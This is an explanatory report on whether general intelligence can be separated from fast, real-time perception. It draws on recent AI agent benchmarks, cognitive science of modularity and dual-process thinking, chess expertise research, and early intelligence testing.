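# General Intelligence, Abstract Reasoning and Real-Time Perception

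## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, and AI researchers call a machine that would have it "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. "General" refers to the range of tasks a system can handle, not how well it does them. In Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. People still disagree about what else a generally intelligent system must have, including whether it must be able to perceive its surroundings and react to them quickly.

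In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), it was the latest of hundreds of long-open problems that AI had solved since September. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 100 small video games. The model passed 75% of the games when they paused while it chose its moves, and 9% when they kept running.

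Most mathematicians could learn to play a simple video game, so we seldom ask whether abstract reasoning and real-time perception belong together in people. The question does arise for an AI model that can do advanced mathematics but struggles with such games. The model may be generally intelligent but slow, just as a chess grandmaster who plays badly at one minute a game is still a grandmaster. Or keeping up with one's surroundings may be a part of intelligence that the model lacks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises a third possibility, that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof does not reach far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and code. Distinguishing these possibilities requires more precise terms than "clever" and "fast".

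### Perception, reasoning and two kinds of speed

Perception means forming a usable representation of the present surroundings from sensory input. A pedestrian at the kerb does this when noticing an approaching van, its distance and its speed. Abstract reasoning means finding and applying rules or relations that do not depend on particular sensory details. If Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carla, then Anna is older than Carla, and the inference is the same whether someone reads the sentence, hears it or feels it in braille. Deliberation is step-by-step thinking that takes time, and more time usually improves the answer. For example, another ten minutes of planning tends to produce a better holiday route.

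*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), counts the intake of text as a separate form of perception because an AI model receives text directly, whereas people take it in only through the eyes, ears or fingertips. Some text, such as a live feed of ticket prices, tells a system about its *present* surroundings, while other text, such as a page of Euclid, does not.

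A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. The players in Aggarwal and Welleck's games were vision-language models that received screenshots and sent back mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes.

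Speed can mean latency or throughput. Latency is the time from an observation to the response it leads to, such as the time a driver takes to reach the brake pedal after the brake lights of the car ahead come on. Throughput is the amount processed per unit of time. A container ship has far more throughput than a motorcycle courier, but the courier can deliver a forgotten passport sooner.

Suppose that a reasoning model reads a whole book in a few seconds and then takes ten seconds to answer "Good morning". Its throughput is far beyond any human reader's, and its latency would make for an odd conversation. Both facts come from the way such models run. They can process the tokens of an input side by side, but they write their output one token after another, because each new token depends on those before it. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*,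 accordingly treat reading time as negligible when the output is long, and take the time for a response to be

T = N × (time per token),

where N is the number of tokens the model writes. At a hundred tokens a second, a thousand tokens of reasoning ahead of the greeting cost ten seconds. More machines need not help: a company that runs twice as many copies of the model doubles its throughput, and each greeting still takes just as long.

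*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records a similar case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the five-in-a-row game Gomoku with ten seconds for each move. Its first decision took 1,501 tokens and 12.52 seconds, much of it spent rechecking coordinates. The move came too late even though the model was generating about 120 tokens a second, many times faster than anyone talks.

### When the environment does not wait

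Anything that acts in the world repeats a loop in which it observes, decides, acts, and then observes the result. AI researchers call such a system an agent. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of this loop side by side.

With a paused clock, the agent receives the current state of the environment and reasons for as long as it likes, and the environment changes only after the agent picks an action. Crosswords, proofs and most programming work this way. With a live clock, the environment has its own update interval and changes when that interval ends, whether or not the agent has finished. If no action is ready by then, the environment uses an empty action instead. In both versions the next state is T(s, a), where s is the current state, a is the action and T is the rule by which the environment changes. When an agent on a live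 clock is late, the next state is T(s, null).

Failing to act also has consequences. In Wen and colleagues' games, when the player is late, a snake keeps moving in the same direction and a cook stands idle. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly 280 metres in ten seconds.

Agents also face what Schneider and colleagues call the stale state problem. An agent that observes a scene at time t and needs a time Δ to decide will act at t + Δ, without having looked at the scene since t. Even if its reasoning is faultless, its action may be wrong because the situation has changed. One of the agents that Wen and colleagues tested steered its snake into a wall by following a plan that ignored how far the snake had moved in the meantime.

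A live clock therefore makes an agent decide how long to think, because each second of thought is a second in which it could have acted. If the clock is paused, the agent can think longer without any penalty in the task. Schneider and colleagues want agents to cut their reasoning short when waiting would hurt them, and to keep thinking when a better decision is worth more than the opportunities they miss. Judging which situation applies looks much like a reasoning problem itself, and the agent has to solve it quickly.

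The two clocks differ only in degree. As Schneider and colleagues point out, the live loop turns into the paused one if the update interval is long enough. A game of chess by post has a live clock in principle, but a player with three days for each move will hardly notice it. Whether a task is "real time" thus depends on how an agent's latency compares with the pace of its surroundings. A machine that takes ten seconds over every decision is fast enough to tend a greenhouse but too slow to return a serve at table tennis.

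Latency also depends on hardware, which makes models harder to compare. Researchers avoid this problem with a token clock, which advances simulated time by a fixed amount for each token the model generates. Tang and colleagues set the rate at 64 tokens per second in their main experiments, so the 1,501 tokens of the Gomoku move would take about 23 simulated seconds on any hardware.

### Four senses of "separable"

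People who ask whether reasoning can be separated from fast perception may be asking about the definition of intelligence, about measurements, about learning or about how a finished system works.

General intelligence is separable from perception in definition if the concept can be explained without mentioning perception. We can explain what it is to be good at chess without mentioning eyesight, since a move is the same whether the player sees the board or hears the moves called out, but we can't explain what it is to be a good lookout that way. Experiments alone will not settle whether "generally intelligent" is more like "good at chess" or "good lookout", because the answer partly depends on what people want the term for. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a well-known proposal by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind treats physical abilities as making a system more general,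 but not as a prerequisite.

In measurement, the question is whether scores in reasoning and perception vary together. Researchers can give a thousand people a reaction-time test and a set of logic puzzles, then see whether the faster people also tend to solve more puzzles. They can make the same kind of comparison across AI systems. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring each system separately on ten faculties, including perception and reasoning, and placing each score within the range of a human sample. A system near the top of that range in reasoning and below the middle in perception would show that the two can differ. Showing that they vary independently would require testing many systems and finding no relationship between their reasoning and perception scores.

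Another question is whether someone could learn one ability without the other. We don't know whether a child who had never seen, heard or touched anything could arrive at the idea of number, and no one can run that experiment. But researchers can control the training of AI models, and Schneider and colleagues report that agents trained only in environments that wait for them to act transfer poorly to environments that don't.

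Separability in operation concerns a system that is already complete. Someone who shuts their eyes and works out a tip is reasoning with very little help from the senses. Musser gives a related example about language instead of perception. People with brain damage can lose the ability to understand or speak words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas maintains that language models, by contrast, have no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities. If that is right, two abilities that are separable in one kind of mind may not be separable in another.

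Inferring one of these claims from another is an easy mistake to make, though the inference is occasionally sound. Beethoven kept composing after he lost his hearing, so for him composition was separable from hearing in operation. But he had learned music as a boy who could hear, so his late quartets are no evidence that a person deaf from birth would have come to write them. Height and arm span are separate by definition, yet they are almost perfectly correlated. Engine power and tyre grip vary more or less independently from car to car, but a car needs both to move. Pupils can learn mathematics without learning French, but their marks in the two subjects may well be correlated, if only because some schools teach both well.

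Even if quick people turn out to be better at puzzles, a slow but brilliant reasoner could still exist, because whatever makes people quick might help them reason without being the only thing that can. A machine that proves theorems without a camera may have learned from text written by people who had eyes and hands, so its ability to work without a camera doesn't settle whether perception is needed to learn to reason.

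The claim that reasoning can exist without perception is different from the claim that perception can exist without reasoning. A hawk has excellent vision but can't prove theorems, which is little evidence about whether anything could prove theorems without ever having seen. This distinction doesn't apply to correlations between the two abilities, which are the same in both directions.

### What a system can do and how it does it

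A definition of a capability specifies what a system can do, while a theory of the process behind it explains how the system does it. A calculator and a schoolchild can both multiply 17 by 24, but they use very different processes. People also differ from each other in this way. One person may solve a geometry problem by picturing the figure and another by using algebra, and an examiner who looks only at the answers will give them the same mark.

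Definitions of AGI have not always separated what a system can do from how it works inside. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, included both when he asked for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that can do the work of a human intelligence. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object to the comparison with the brain. The models that now succeed do not learn as humans do, which suggests that a system need not copy the brain's processes to qualify. Burnell and colleagues likewise consider only what a system accomplishes and leave open how it is built, a distinction they take from the vision scientist David Marr.

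The case for this policy is mostly practical. Anyone can set a system a task and check the result, whereas the inner workings of large models are hard to read. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that Morris and colleagues allow for processes to be included in later definitions if research into those workings makes processes measurable. But a capability score can hide whether a system's reasoning depends on perceptual machinery. Two systems might do equally well on a reasoning test, even though one relies on that machinery to run what amounts to a mental picture and the other manipulates symbols.

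Speed does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Evaluators can measure it from outside, like any capability, and some tasks require it. As Burnell and colleagues observe, a self-driving car fails if it recognises a hazard too late. They regard processing speed as partly cognitive, since it depends on a system's strategies and how well it uses its knowledge. But speed also depends on the hardware and the network, so the same model answers sooner on a faster chip without having learned anything. Burnell and colleagues therefore leave speed off their list of ten faculties, but ask evaluators to measure it across all of them.

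## Perception versus reasoning, and fast versus slow thinking

Whether a task depends on the senses is separate from how much time it takes, and all four combinations are common. People often merge the two distinctions into one, with seeing and reacting on one side and slow, careful reasoning on the other. Playing a video game and proving a theorem differ in both respects, since the game requires a player to watch a screen and respond quickly, while the proof requires neither.

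| | Sensory | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Recognising a face | A chess master's first idea for a move |
| **Slow** | Searching an X-ray for a tumour | Proving a theorem |

A radiologist may spend minutes deciding whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is a rib or a growth. This is deliberation, even though all the information is visual. A chess master often thinks of a good move within a second or two, but the choice is abstract because it depends on how the pieces relate to each other, not on how the board looks.

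Some tasks use both fast perception and slower search. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest films for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes around the image. The radiologists still detected about 70% of the abnormalities, compared with 97% when they could search for as long as they wanted.

The top row of the table is automatic processing, which is fast, runs without deliberate steps, and may be sensory or abstract. A test that changes only one of the table's two dimensions is much more informative than a comparison that changes both. In Aggarwal and Welleck's video games, for example, the model had to read screenshots whether or not the game paused, so the need to see doesn't explain why it scored much lower when the game ran in real time.

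### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument for a sharp line between perception and reasoning in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He proposed that the mind takes in the world through modules, which are specialised systems for jobs such as analysing shapes or parsing sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features that Fodor attributed to modules, including a narrow subject matter, automatic operation and speed. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can use only its input and the information stored inside it, not anything else the person knows.

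The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two horizontal lines are the same length, but one has ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other has reversed arrowheads, with the fins spreading outwards. The line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer, even after you have measured both with a ruler. We should expect this if the visual system has no access to your belief that the lines are equal.

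Encapsulation also helps explain why perception is fast, since a system that uses less information has less to search. Fodor counted a process as fast if it took half a second or less. In one experiment he cited, people matched pictures to descriptions with 70% accuracy when each picture appeared for 125 milliseconds, and 96% at 167 milliseconds.

Fodor thought that the systems we use to form beliefs and make plans could not be encapsulated, because reasoning needs wide access to memory. Almost anything a person knows might bear on a question. A botanist's finding could in principle matter to an astronomer, if someone noticed the connection. We also prefer beliefs that keep our whole picture of the world simple, and no system could judge that with access to only a small part of the picture.

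In Fodor's theory the two distinctions coincide, because modules are both perceptual and fast. But he was describing a tendency, and his argument doesn't rule out a fast process that draws on years of learning about an abstract subject, or a slow process that works on what a person is currently seeing. Later theorists loosened the connection further. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that reasoning is modular too, had to drop both speed and Fodor's strict form of encapsulation from the definition of a module.

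### How much of vision is closed to belief?

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a narrower claim than Fodor's. *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (Pylyshyn, 1999) argues that beliefs and goals can't alter the computation in "early vision", the stage that works out the shapes and surfaces of objects from the light that reaches the eyes. Pylyshyn accepts that what people believe about a scene depends on what they know and expect, but he argues that this influence occurs either before early vision, when beliefs and goals direct attention to a place or a property, or after it, when the person decides what the object is.

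Pylyshyn's example of the later stage is recognising someone as Ms Jones. Early vision represents a person's appearance, but judging that she is the Ms Jones you know may draw on anything you remember about her, including where she is supposed to be today. Even the most obvious example of fast perception in the table therefore involves more than early vision in Pylyshyn's sense.

This is also the main weakness of the claim as a defence of a general border. *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999) objects that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one that most rival theories are about. Edelman (1998), in *No reconstruction, no impenetrability (at least not much)*, goes further and disputes that the purpose of early vision is to reconstruct surfaces, or that its intermediate stages are inaccessible.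 The first objection is hard to answer because a usable representation of one's surroundings normally includes what the objects in them are.

Researchers also disagree about where the Müller-Lyer illusion comes from. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies and reported that some groups hardly saw it. They suggested that people acquire the illusion by growing up among buildings with straight edges and square corners. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly wrong. Guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line that looks longer to us, and pigeons, horses and bearded dragons also show the effect. People born blind show it too, soon after surgery gives them sight. Amir and Firestone also found the original cross-cultural results inconsistent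 and the research practices poor.

The argument about culture isn't over. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes newer work in which Himba villagers in Namibia tended to notice circles in an ambiguous image where British and American city dwellers first noticed rectangles. But even if Segall had been right, vision could still be encapsulated. A lifetime among square corners might shape the visual system even if a new belief has no effect on it. In this report's terms, vision would then be separable from belief in operation but still depend on experience to develop.

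### Reports that desires and beliefs change what people see

Many psychologists have claimed to find that thought directly affects sight. They have reported, for example, that chocolate looks closer than something disgusting and that hills look steeper to someone wearing a heavy backpack. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects, and argued that none provides compelling evidence.

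One test is based on a mistake in art history. El Greco painted elongated figures, which some critics mistakenly attributed to an eye defect that made the world look stretched to him. The same defect would have stretched his view of the canvas, so the two distortions would have cancelled out and his figures would have had normal proportions.

Firestone and Scholl applied this to a study in which people who had been thinking about their own unethical actions rated a room as less bright. The original study used a numerical scale, which Firestone and Scholl replaced with patches of grey. If bad memories made everything look darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should have vanished. But people still picked a darker patch, so the memories had not changed how the room looked. Firestone and Scholl also found that people who held a wide rod and then judged the width of a doorway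 reported a narrower opening, even when they answered by setting the width of a second doorway.

The test shows that these effects involve something other than sight, such as a judgement or a guess about what the experimenter wants. It works only where a distortion should affect the scene and the measuring device equally, so it can't show the same for every paper on the list. Elsewhere, Firestone and Scholl have to rely on other arguments, for instance that a change of attention alters the input to vision but not how vision processes it.

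Some of the harder cases for encapsulation come from hearing. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word, listeners hear "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in a sentence about an orange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a sign that speech perception responds to the meaning of the context, because the language system's own word list contains both words and doesn't determine which one is heard.

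### Perception as inference

A much older view holds that perceiving is a kind of reasoning. In the nineteenth century the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described vision as "unconscious inference". The light that reaches the eye is ambiguous. A small nearby object and a large distant one can cast the same image, so the brain has to work out which scene is more likely. Jerome Bruner revived the idea in the 1940s and 1950s and concluded that perception differs from thought only in that some of its input comes from the senses.

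The modern version uses probability theory. By Bayes' rule,

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene),

where the last term is the prior, or how likely the scene was before the image arrived. Suppose that you see a dark shape beside a road at dusk. A dog would produce that image twice as often as a rubbish bag would, but bags are five times as common on this road. The odds are then five to two in favour of a bag, although the image by itself favours a dog.

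Predictive processing is a theory of how the brain might carry out such calculations. Higher levels of the brain continually send predictions down to lower levels, which send back only the error, the part of the signal that the predictions missed. The higher levels then revise their estimate to reduce the error. In the simplest case, with a single quantity such as distance and bell-shaped uncertainty, the new estimate is

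estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction), with K = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_o²),

where σ_p² is the variance (uncertainty) of the prediction and σ_o² that of the observation. In clear daylight the observation is reliable, K is close to 1 and the senses dominate. In fog K is close to 0, and the estimate stays near what the person expected.

The theory therefore predicts that expectations will change how things look, especially when the sensory evidence is weak. Encapsulation predicts that expectations will change where people look and what they guess, but that appearances will stay the same once experimenters control for both, even when the evidence is weak.

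The Müller-Lyer illusion fits encapsulation more easily. If knowledge feeds into perception, measuring the lines and learning that they are equal should remove the illusion, but it doesn't. A supporter of predictive processing can reply that the illusion comes from a low-level prior about how lines and corners usually go together, which a belief about two particular lines cannot reach. This reply is reasonable but concedes a lot to encapsulation. Firestone and Scholl point out that assumptions built into the visual system are compatible with encapsulation, as long as they operate regardless of what the person believes. A brain that makes inferences at every level but keeps explicit beliefs from influencing the lower ones would be consistent with both Helmholtz's and Pylyshyn's views.

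The two sides therefore disagree less about whether vision performs inference than about whether that inference uses a person's beliefs. Andy Clark, a philosopher and leading advocate of predictive processing, wrote in 2013 that the theory makes the line between perception and cognition fuzzy, perhaps vanishing. The experiments so far don't support such a strong claim for basic properties such as length and brightness, but they are much more compatible with it for recognition and understanding speech.

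### A border that allows influence

The philosopher Ned Block accepts that thought affects perception but maintains that the two differ in kind. His book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) argues that perception is iconic, meaning that it represents things roughly as a picture does, and that it needs no concepts and does not take the form of statements. Thought need not be picture-like, and it typically combines concepts into statements. For example, a statement can express that a cat is either on the rug or in the garden, but no single photograph can show this.

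Block also looks for signs that experimenters can test. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, lists four: adaptation, rivalry, pop-out and illusory contours. In adaptation, prolonged exposure to one thing biases how we perceive the next, so a surface looks yellowish after a minute of staring at blue. In pop-out, a single red flower is obvious in a field of blue ones, whereas a single prime number among other numbers is not. Firestone and Phillips (2023), in *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, explain how such signs can settle a disputed case. After staring at happy faces, people see neutral faces as angry, which suggests that we see happiness in a face and don't merely infer it.

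Critics have focused on the claim about pictures. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) argues that much of thought depends on iconic representations too. Imagining a sofa turning to work out whether it will fit through a door seems to be an example. Firestone and Phillips raise the opposite difficulty, that we appear to perceive causes and even possibilities, and it isn't obvious how a picture could represent those.

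*Between Perception and Thought* proposes instead to distinguish perception from thinking by whether it depends on a stimulus. Roughly, perception requires the thing perceived to be affecting the senses now, and thinking doesn't. This seems the most useful version of the distinction for questions about general intelligence. It matches the ordinary idea that perception concerns present surroundings, and it assumes nothing about a system's internal format, which in an AI model may be nothing like a picture or a sentence.

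Firestone and Phillips also mention speed as a sign of seeing. We open our eyes and see a room at once, while a scientist who had to infer the room from the signals in the retina would need days. But this example compares a finished visual system with a person doing unfamiliar work step by step. It shows that vision is fast, but it is little evidence on whether fast processes must be perceptual.

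### What makes a process "fast" or "slow"

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the distinction between fast and slow thinking in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), calling the intuitive kind "System 1" and the effortful kind "System 2". He also used the Müller-Lyer illusion. One line still looks longer because of System 1, even after we have measured both, and we need System 2 to remember that they are equal. Amir and Firestone quote Fodor, Pylyshyn and Kahneman all using the same figure. The illusion is both perceptual and automatic, so it suits all three writers but can't show whether being perceptual and being automatic are the same thing.

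In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes, because "System 1" suggests a single system where there are many. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears. It uses little working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. A Type 2 process needs working memory and lets a person reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from what they believe, as when someone plans for a train strike that may not happen.

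Evans and Stanovich treat only those features as defining. They consider the other commonly listed contrasts, such as fast versus slow and unconscious versus conscious, typical but not essential. They call it a fallacy to conclude that a process is Type 1 because it is fast. Type 2 reasoning can be slow and careful or quick and casual. It tends to be slow because working memory holds little and processes it in sequence, but a short chain of reasoning may take only a moment. Evans and Stanovich also reject the idea that Type 1 thinking is always tied to concrete detail and Type 2 thinking is always abstract.

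Belief bias is an example of automatic processing in an abstract task. In experiments by Evans and colleagues in 1983, people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. The premises of one argument were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. 71% of the participants accepted this argument, but only 10% accepted one of the same form which concluded that some millionaires are not rich people.

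The participants could read both arguments, so perception was not the problem. Their existing beliefs about the conclusion supplied a quick answer, and many participants didn't override it. When later experimenters gave people less time or made them remember something else while they reasoned, logical accuracy fell and belief bias rose. Evans and Stanovich take this as evidence for two types of process, because simply making the task harder should have produced more random errors rather than more errors in one direction.

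Critics Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that intuition and deliberation both follow rules and that one kind of process can explain both. They also note that the features said to distinguish the two often don't occur together. Six pairs of features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but a strict two-system theory would permit only two. Evans and Stanovich answer that they never claimed perfect alignment. This is a fair defence of their own theory, but if the features don't always occur together, nobody can infer from a system's speed how it reached its answer.

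### How practice makes reasoning fast

For Evans and Stanovich, Type 1 processes include many rules and decisions that people have practised until they became automatic. Practice can therefore move a problem from the slow row of the table to the fast one. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon studied how this happens in chess players, building on earlier work by the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot.

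Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory on an empty board. With middle-game positions from real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed around 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three remembered only a few pieces.

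The master therefore did not have a better general memory for where pieces stand. Chase and Simon concluded that strong players remember familiar groups, or chunks, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Their timings of the players supported this. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to attack or defend each other or to stand close together, and longer pauses seemed to separate one chunk from the next. Simon and a colleague later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. If masters also associate these patterns with moves that usually work, they can find a good move without calculating, just as a reader recognizes a word without spelling it out.

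Three players are a very small sample, and later research has corrected one detail. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon combined the results of many experiments and found that masters do remember random positions slightly better than weaker players. This supports the explanation, since the advantage probably comes from the few familiar patterns that even a random board contains by chance.

It is less clear how much of chess skill is fast recognition. Bruce Burns reported in 2004 that results in blitz chess, where players have less than 5% of the normal time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings. This suggests that much of strong players' advantage is available almost immediately. But in a 2012 study, Jerad Moxley and colleagues asked players to name the first move that came to mind and then to think for longer. Experts had better first moves, but both they and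 the weaker players improved with more thought.

Chase and Simon called what the chess master does "perception", which can be misleading because a beginner's eyesight is just as good. The master has gained a stock of abstract relations that come to mind without effort. Recognizing them belongs in the fast, abstract cell, even though it feels like seeing.

### Human time scales

In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot measured how quickly people can classify a scene. They flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds each. Participants, who had never seen the photographs before, released a button if the picture contained an animal, and they were right about 94% of the time. Scalp recordings showed that brain activity for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

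That figure covers only part of the task. The hand response typically took more than 400 milliseconds. The figure may also underestimate how long recognition takes. Jeffrey Johnson and Bruno Olshausen argued in 2003 that the earliest difference reflects simple visual features that happen to be more common in animal pictures, and that the signal that tracks recognition comes somewhat later and varies more.

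Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had already drawn a general conclusion from such speeds in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If a person recognises something in half a second and each neural step takes five milliseconds, there is time for

500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100 steps

in sequence. A computer program of the period would have needed millions. The brain must therefore do a great deal at each step, with huge numbers of neurons working side by side. The limit applies to the length of the chain and not to the total amount of computation. It also applies to fast abstract judgements as much as to vision, so a chess master who finds a move in half a second has no more than 100 steps either. An hour on a proof leaves room for 720,000.

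A third estimate, from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather around a billion bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. In their typing example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. They get similar figures for tasks as different as playing video games and memorising digits. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* compares human throughput with the roughly 8 million bits per second of a good video stream.

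The number depends heavily on what one counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure includes only differences that change the outcome of the task, so hitting a different key counts but hitting the same key slightly harder does not. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that this omits most of what the brain does to control the body. Someone who types while standing on a moving train constantly corrects their posture, and none of those corrections appears in the text.

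The comparison with the senses is also uneven. The billion bits describe raw signals, which are mostly redundant because neighbouring points in an image are usually alike. The ten bits describe the choices left after we discard everything irrelevant to the task. This gap is unsurprising, since a security camera linked to an alarm would show a similar one. Still, the estimate fairly describes how slowly people make deliberate choices. It is about the same for perceptual and memory tasks, so the bottleneck isn't specific to abstract reasoning.

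### Training and search in machines

Researchers can precisely measure a version of this distinction in game-playing programs. A program can rely on trained judgement, in which a neural network takes in the position and produces a move after a fixed amount of computation. Or it can search, trying out moves, replies and further moves before choosing one. Training takes a great deal of computation but happens only once, whereas search takes some computation at every move.

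AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, used both fast and slow thinking. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one. When the network chose moves without search, it reached 3,055, close to the rating of the program that had beaten the European champion two years earlier.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took trained judgement much further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish, a leading chess program that uses search, estimated the chance of winning. The network learned to predict these estimates, then played the move with the highest predicted chance. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against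 human players on the website Lichess, although its rating against other programs was much lower.

This network fits the fast, abstract cell of the table very well. It received the position as a line of text, so it had no board to look at. But its judgement came from searches that another program, Stockfish, had done in advance. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of some 15 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy about 24 years. Training compressed that work into the network, much as years of study give a chess master a first idea that is usually good.

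Andy Jones measured the exchange rate between the two in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many agents to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied the size of the board, the amount of training and the amount of search. For a given playing strength, ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much at the time of play. In symbols this is roughly

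C_play ∝ C_train^(−1.2),

since 10^1.2 is about 16. The exchange stops when the agent no longer searches at all.

Given this trade-off, an agent with a tight time limit can make up for much of its lost thinking time by training beforehand, provided that the training problems resemble those it will meet. Hex is a small game with fixed rules and an unlimited supply of practice, so the exact rate at which training replaces thinking time probably won't carry over to other tasks.

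Language models can also substitute extra computation while answering for more training, but with a clearer limit. Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that, for the same total computation, a model given extra computation while answering could outperform one 14 times larger on mathematics problems that the smaller model could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, more training was more effective. In the other direction, Ping Yu and colleagues tried in 2024 to train language models to answer directly, without the intermediate steps they had previously used. This worked for several tasks but failed for mathematics problems that needed a long chain of thought.

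It isn't always clear from outside whether a network is perceiving or reasoning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with its search switched off. In certain tactical positions, the network represented moves that it would make later in the sequence. The researchers could predict its best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy, and interfering with the relevant activity made its choice of the immediate move worse. The network seems to look ahead a little within a single pass, which takes a fixed and short time. A fast answer may therefore contain some of the structure of slow reasoning, for a limited number of steps.

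## What human intelligence tests show about speed and the senses

Some people react faster than others, some can hear smaller differences in pitch, and some solve harder puzzles. Psychologists have studied how much these groups overlap for more than a century, so their work is the best source of evidence on whether tests can measure reasoning and fast perception separately. They mostly report their results as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests line up perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and a negative value means that high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. Faster people have shorter reaction times, so a link between speed and intelligence appears as a negative correlation between reaction time and intelligence scores.

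### Spearman's schoolchildren

In the 1880s Francis Galton measured the eyesight, hearing and reactions of thousands of visitors to his London laboratory. He reasoned that all knowledge arrives through the senses, so the most able people should have the sharpest senses. But according to *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, two early studies compared measurements like these with yardsticks such as academic grades and found essentially no relationship.

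The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), thought that careless measurement had hidden the link. Errors in either test pull a correlation towards zero, and he proposed a correction:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeated measurements of the same thing. After applying the formula to schoolchildren's results, he checked it by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, because both often missed. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, and 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36) is almost exactly 1, as it should be for two people aiming at the same bands.

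The schoolchildren included 24 at a village school, whom Spearman had tested on how well they could tell apart shades of light, weights and musical pitches. Three people ranked the same children for cleverness in school or common sense outside it. All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, and they averaged 0.38. The rankings correlated with each other at 0.55, and the senses correlated with each other at 0.25, so the corrected figure was 0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. He concluded that what the senses have in common is also what the different kinds of intelligence have in common.

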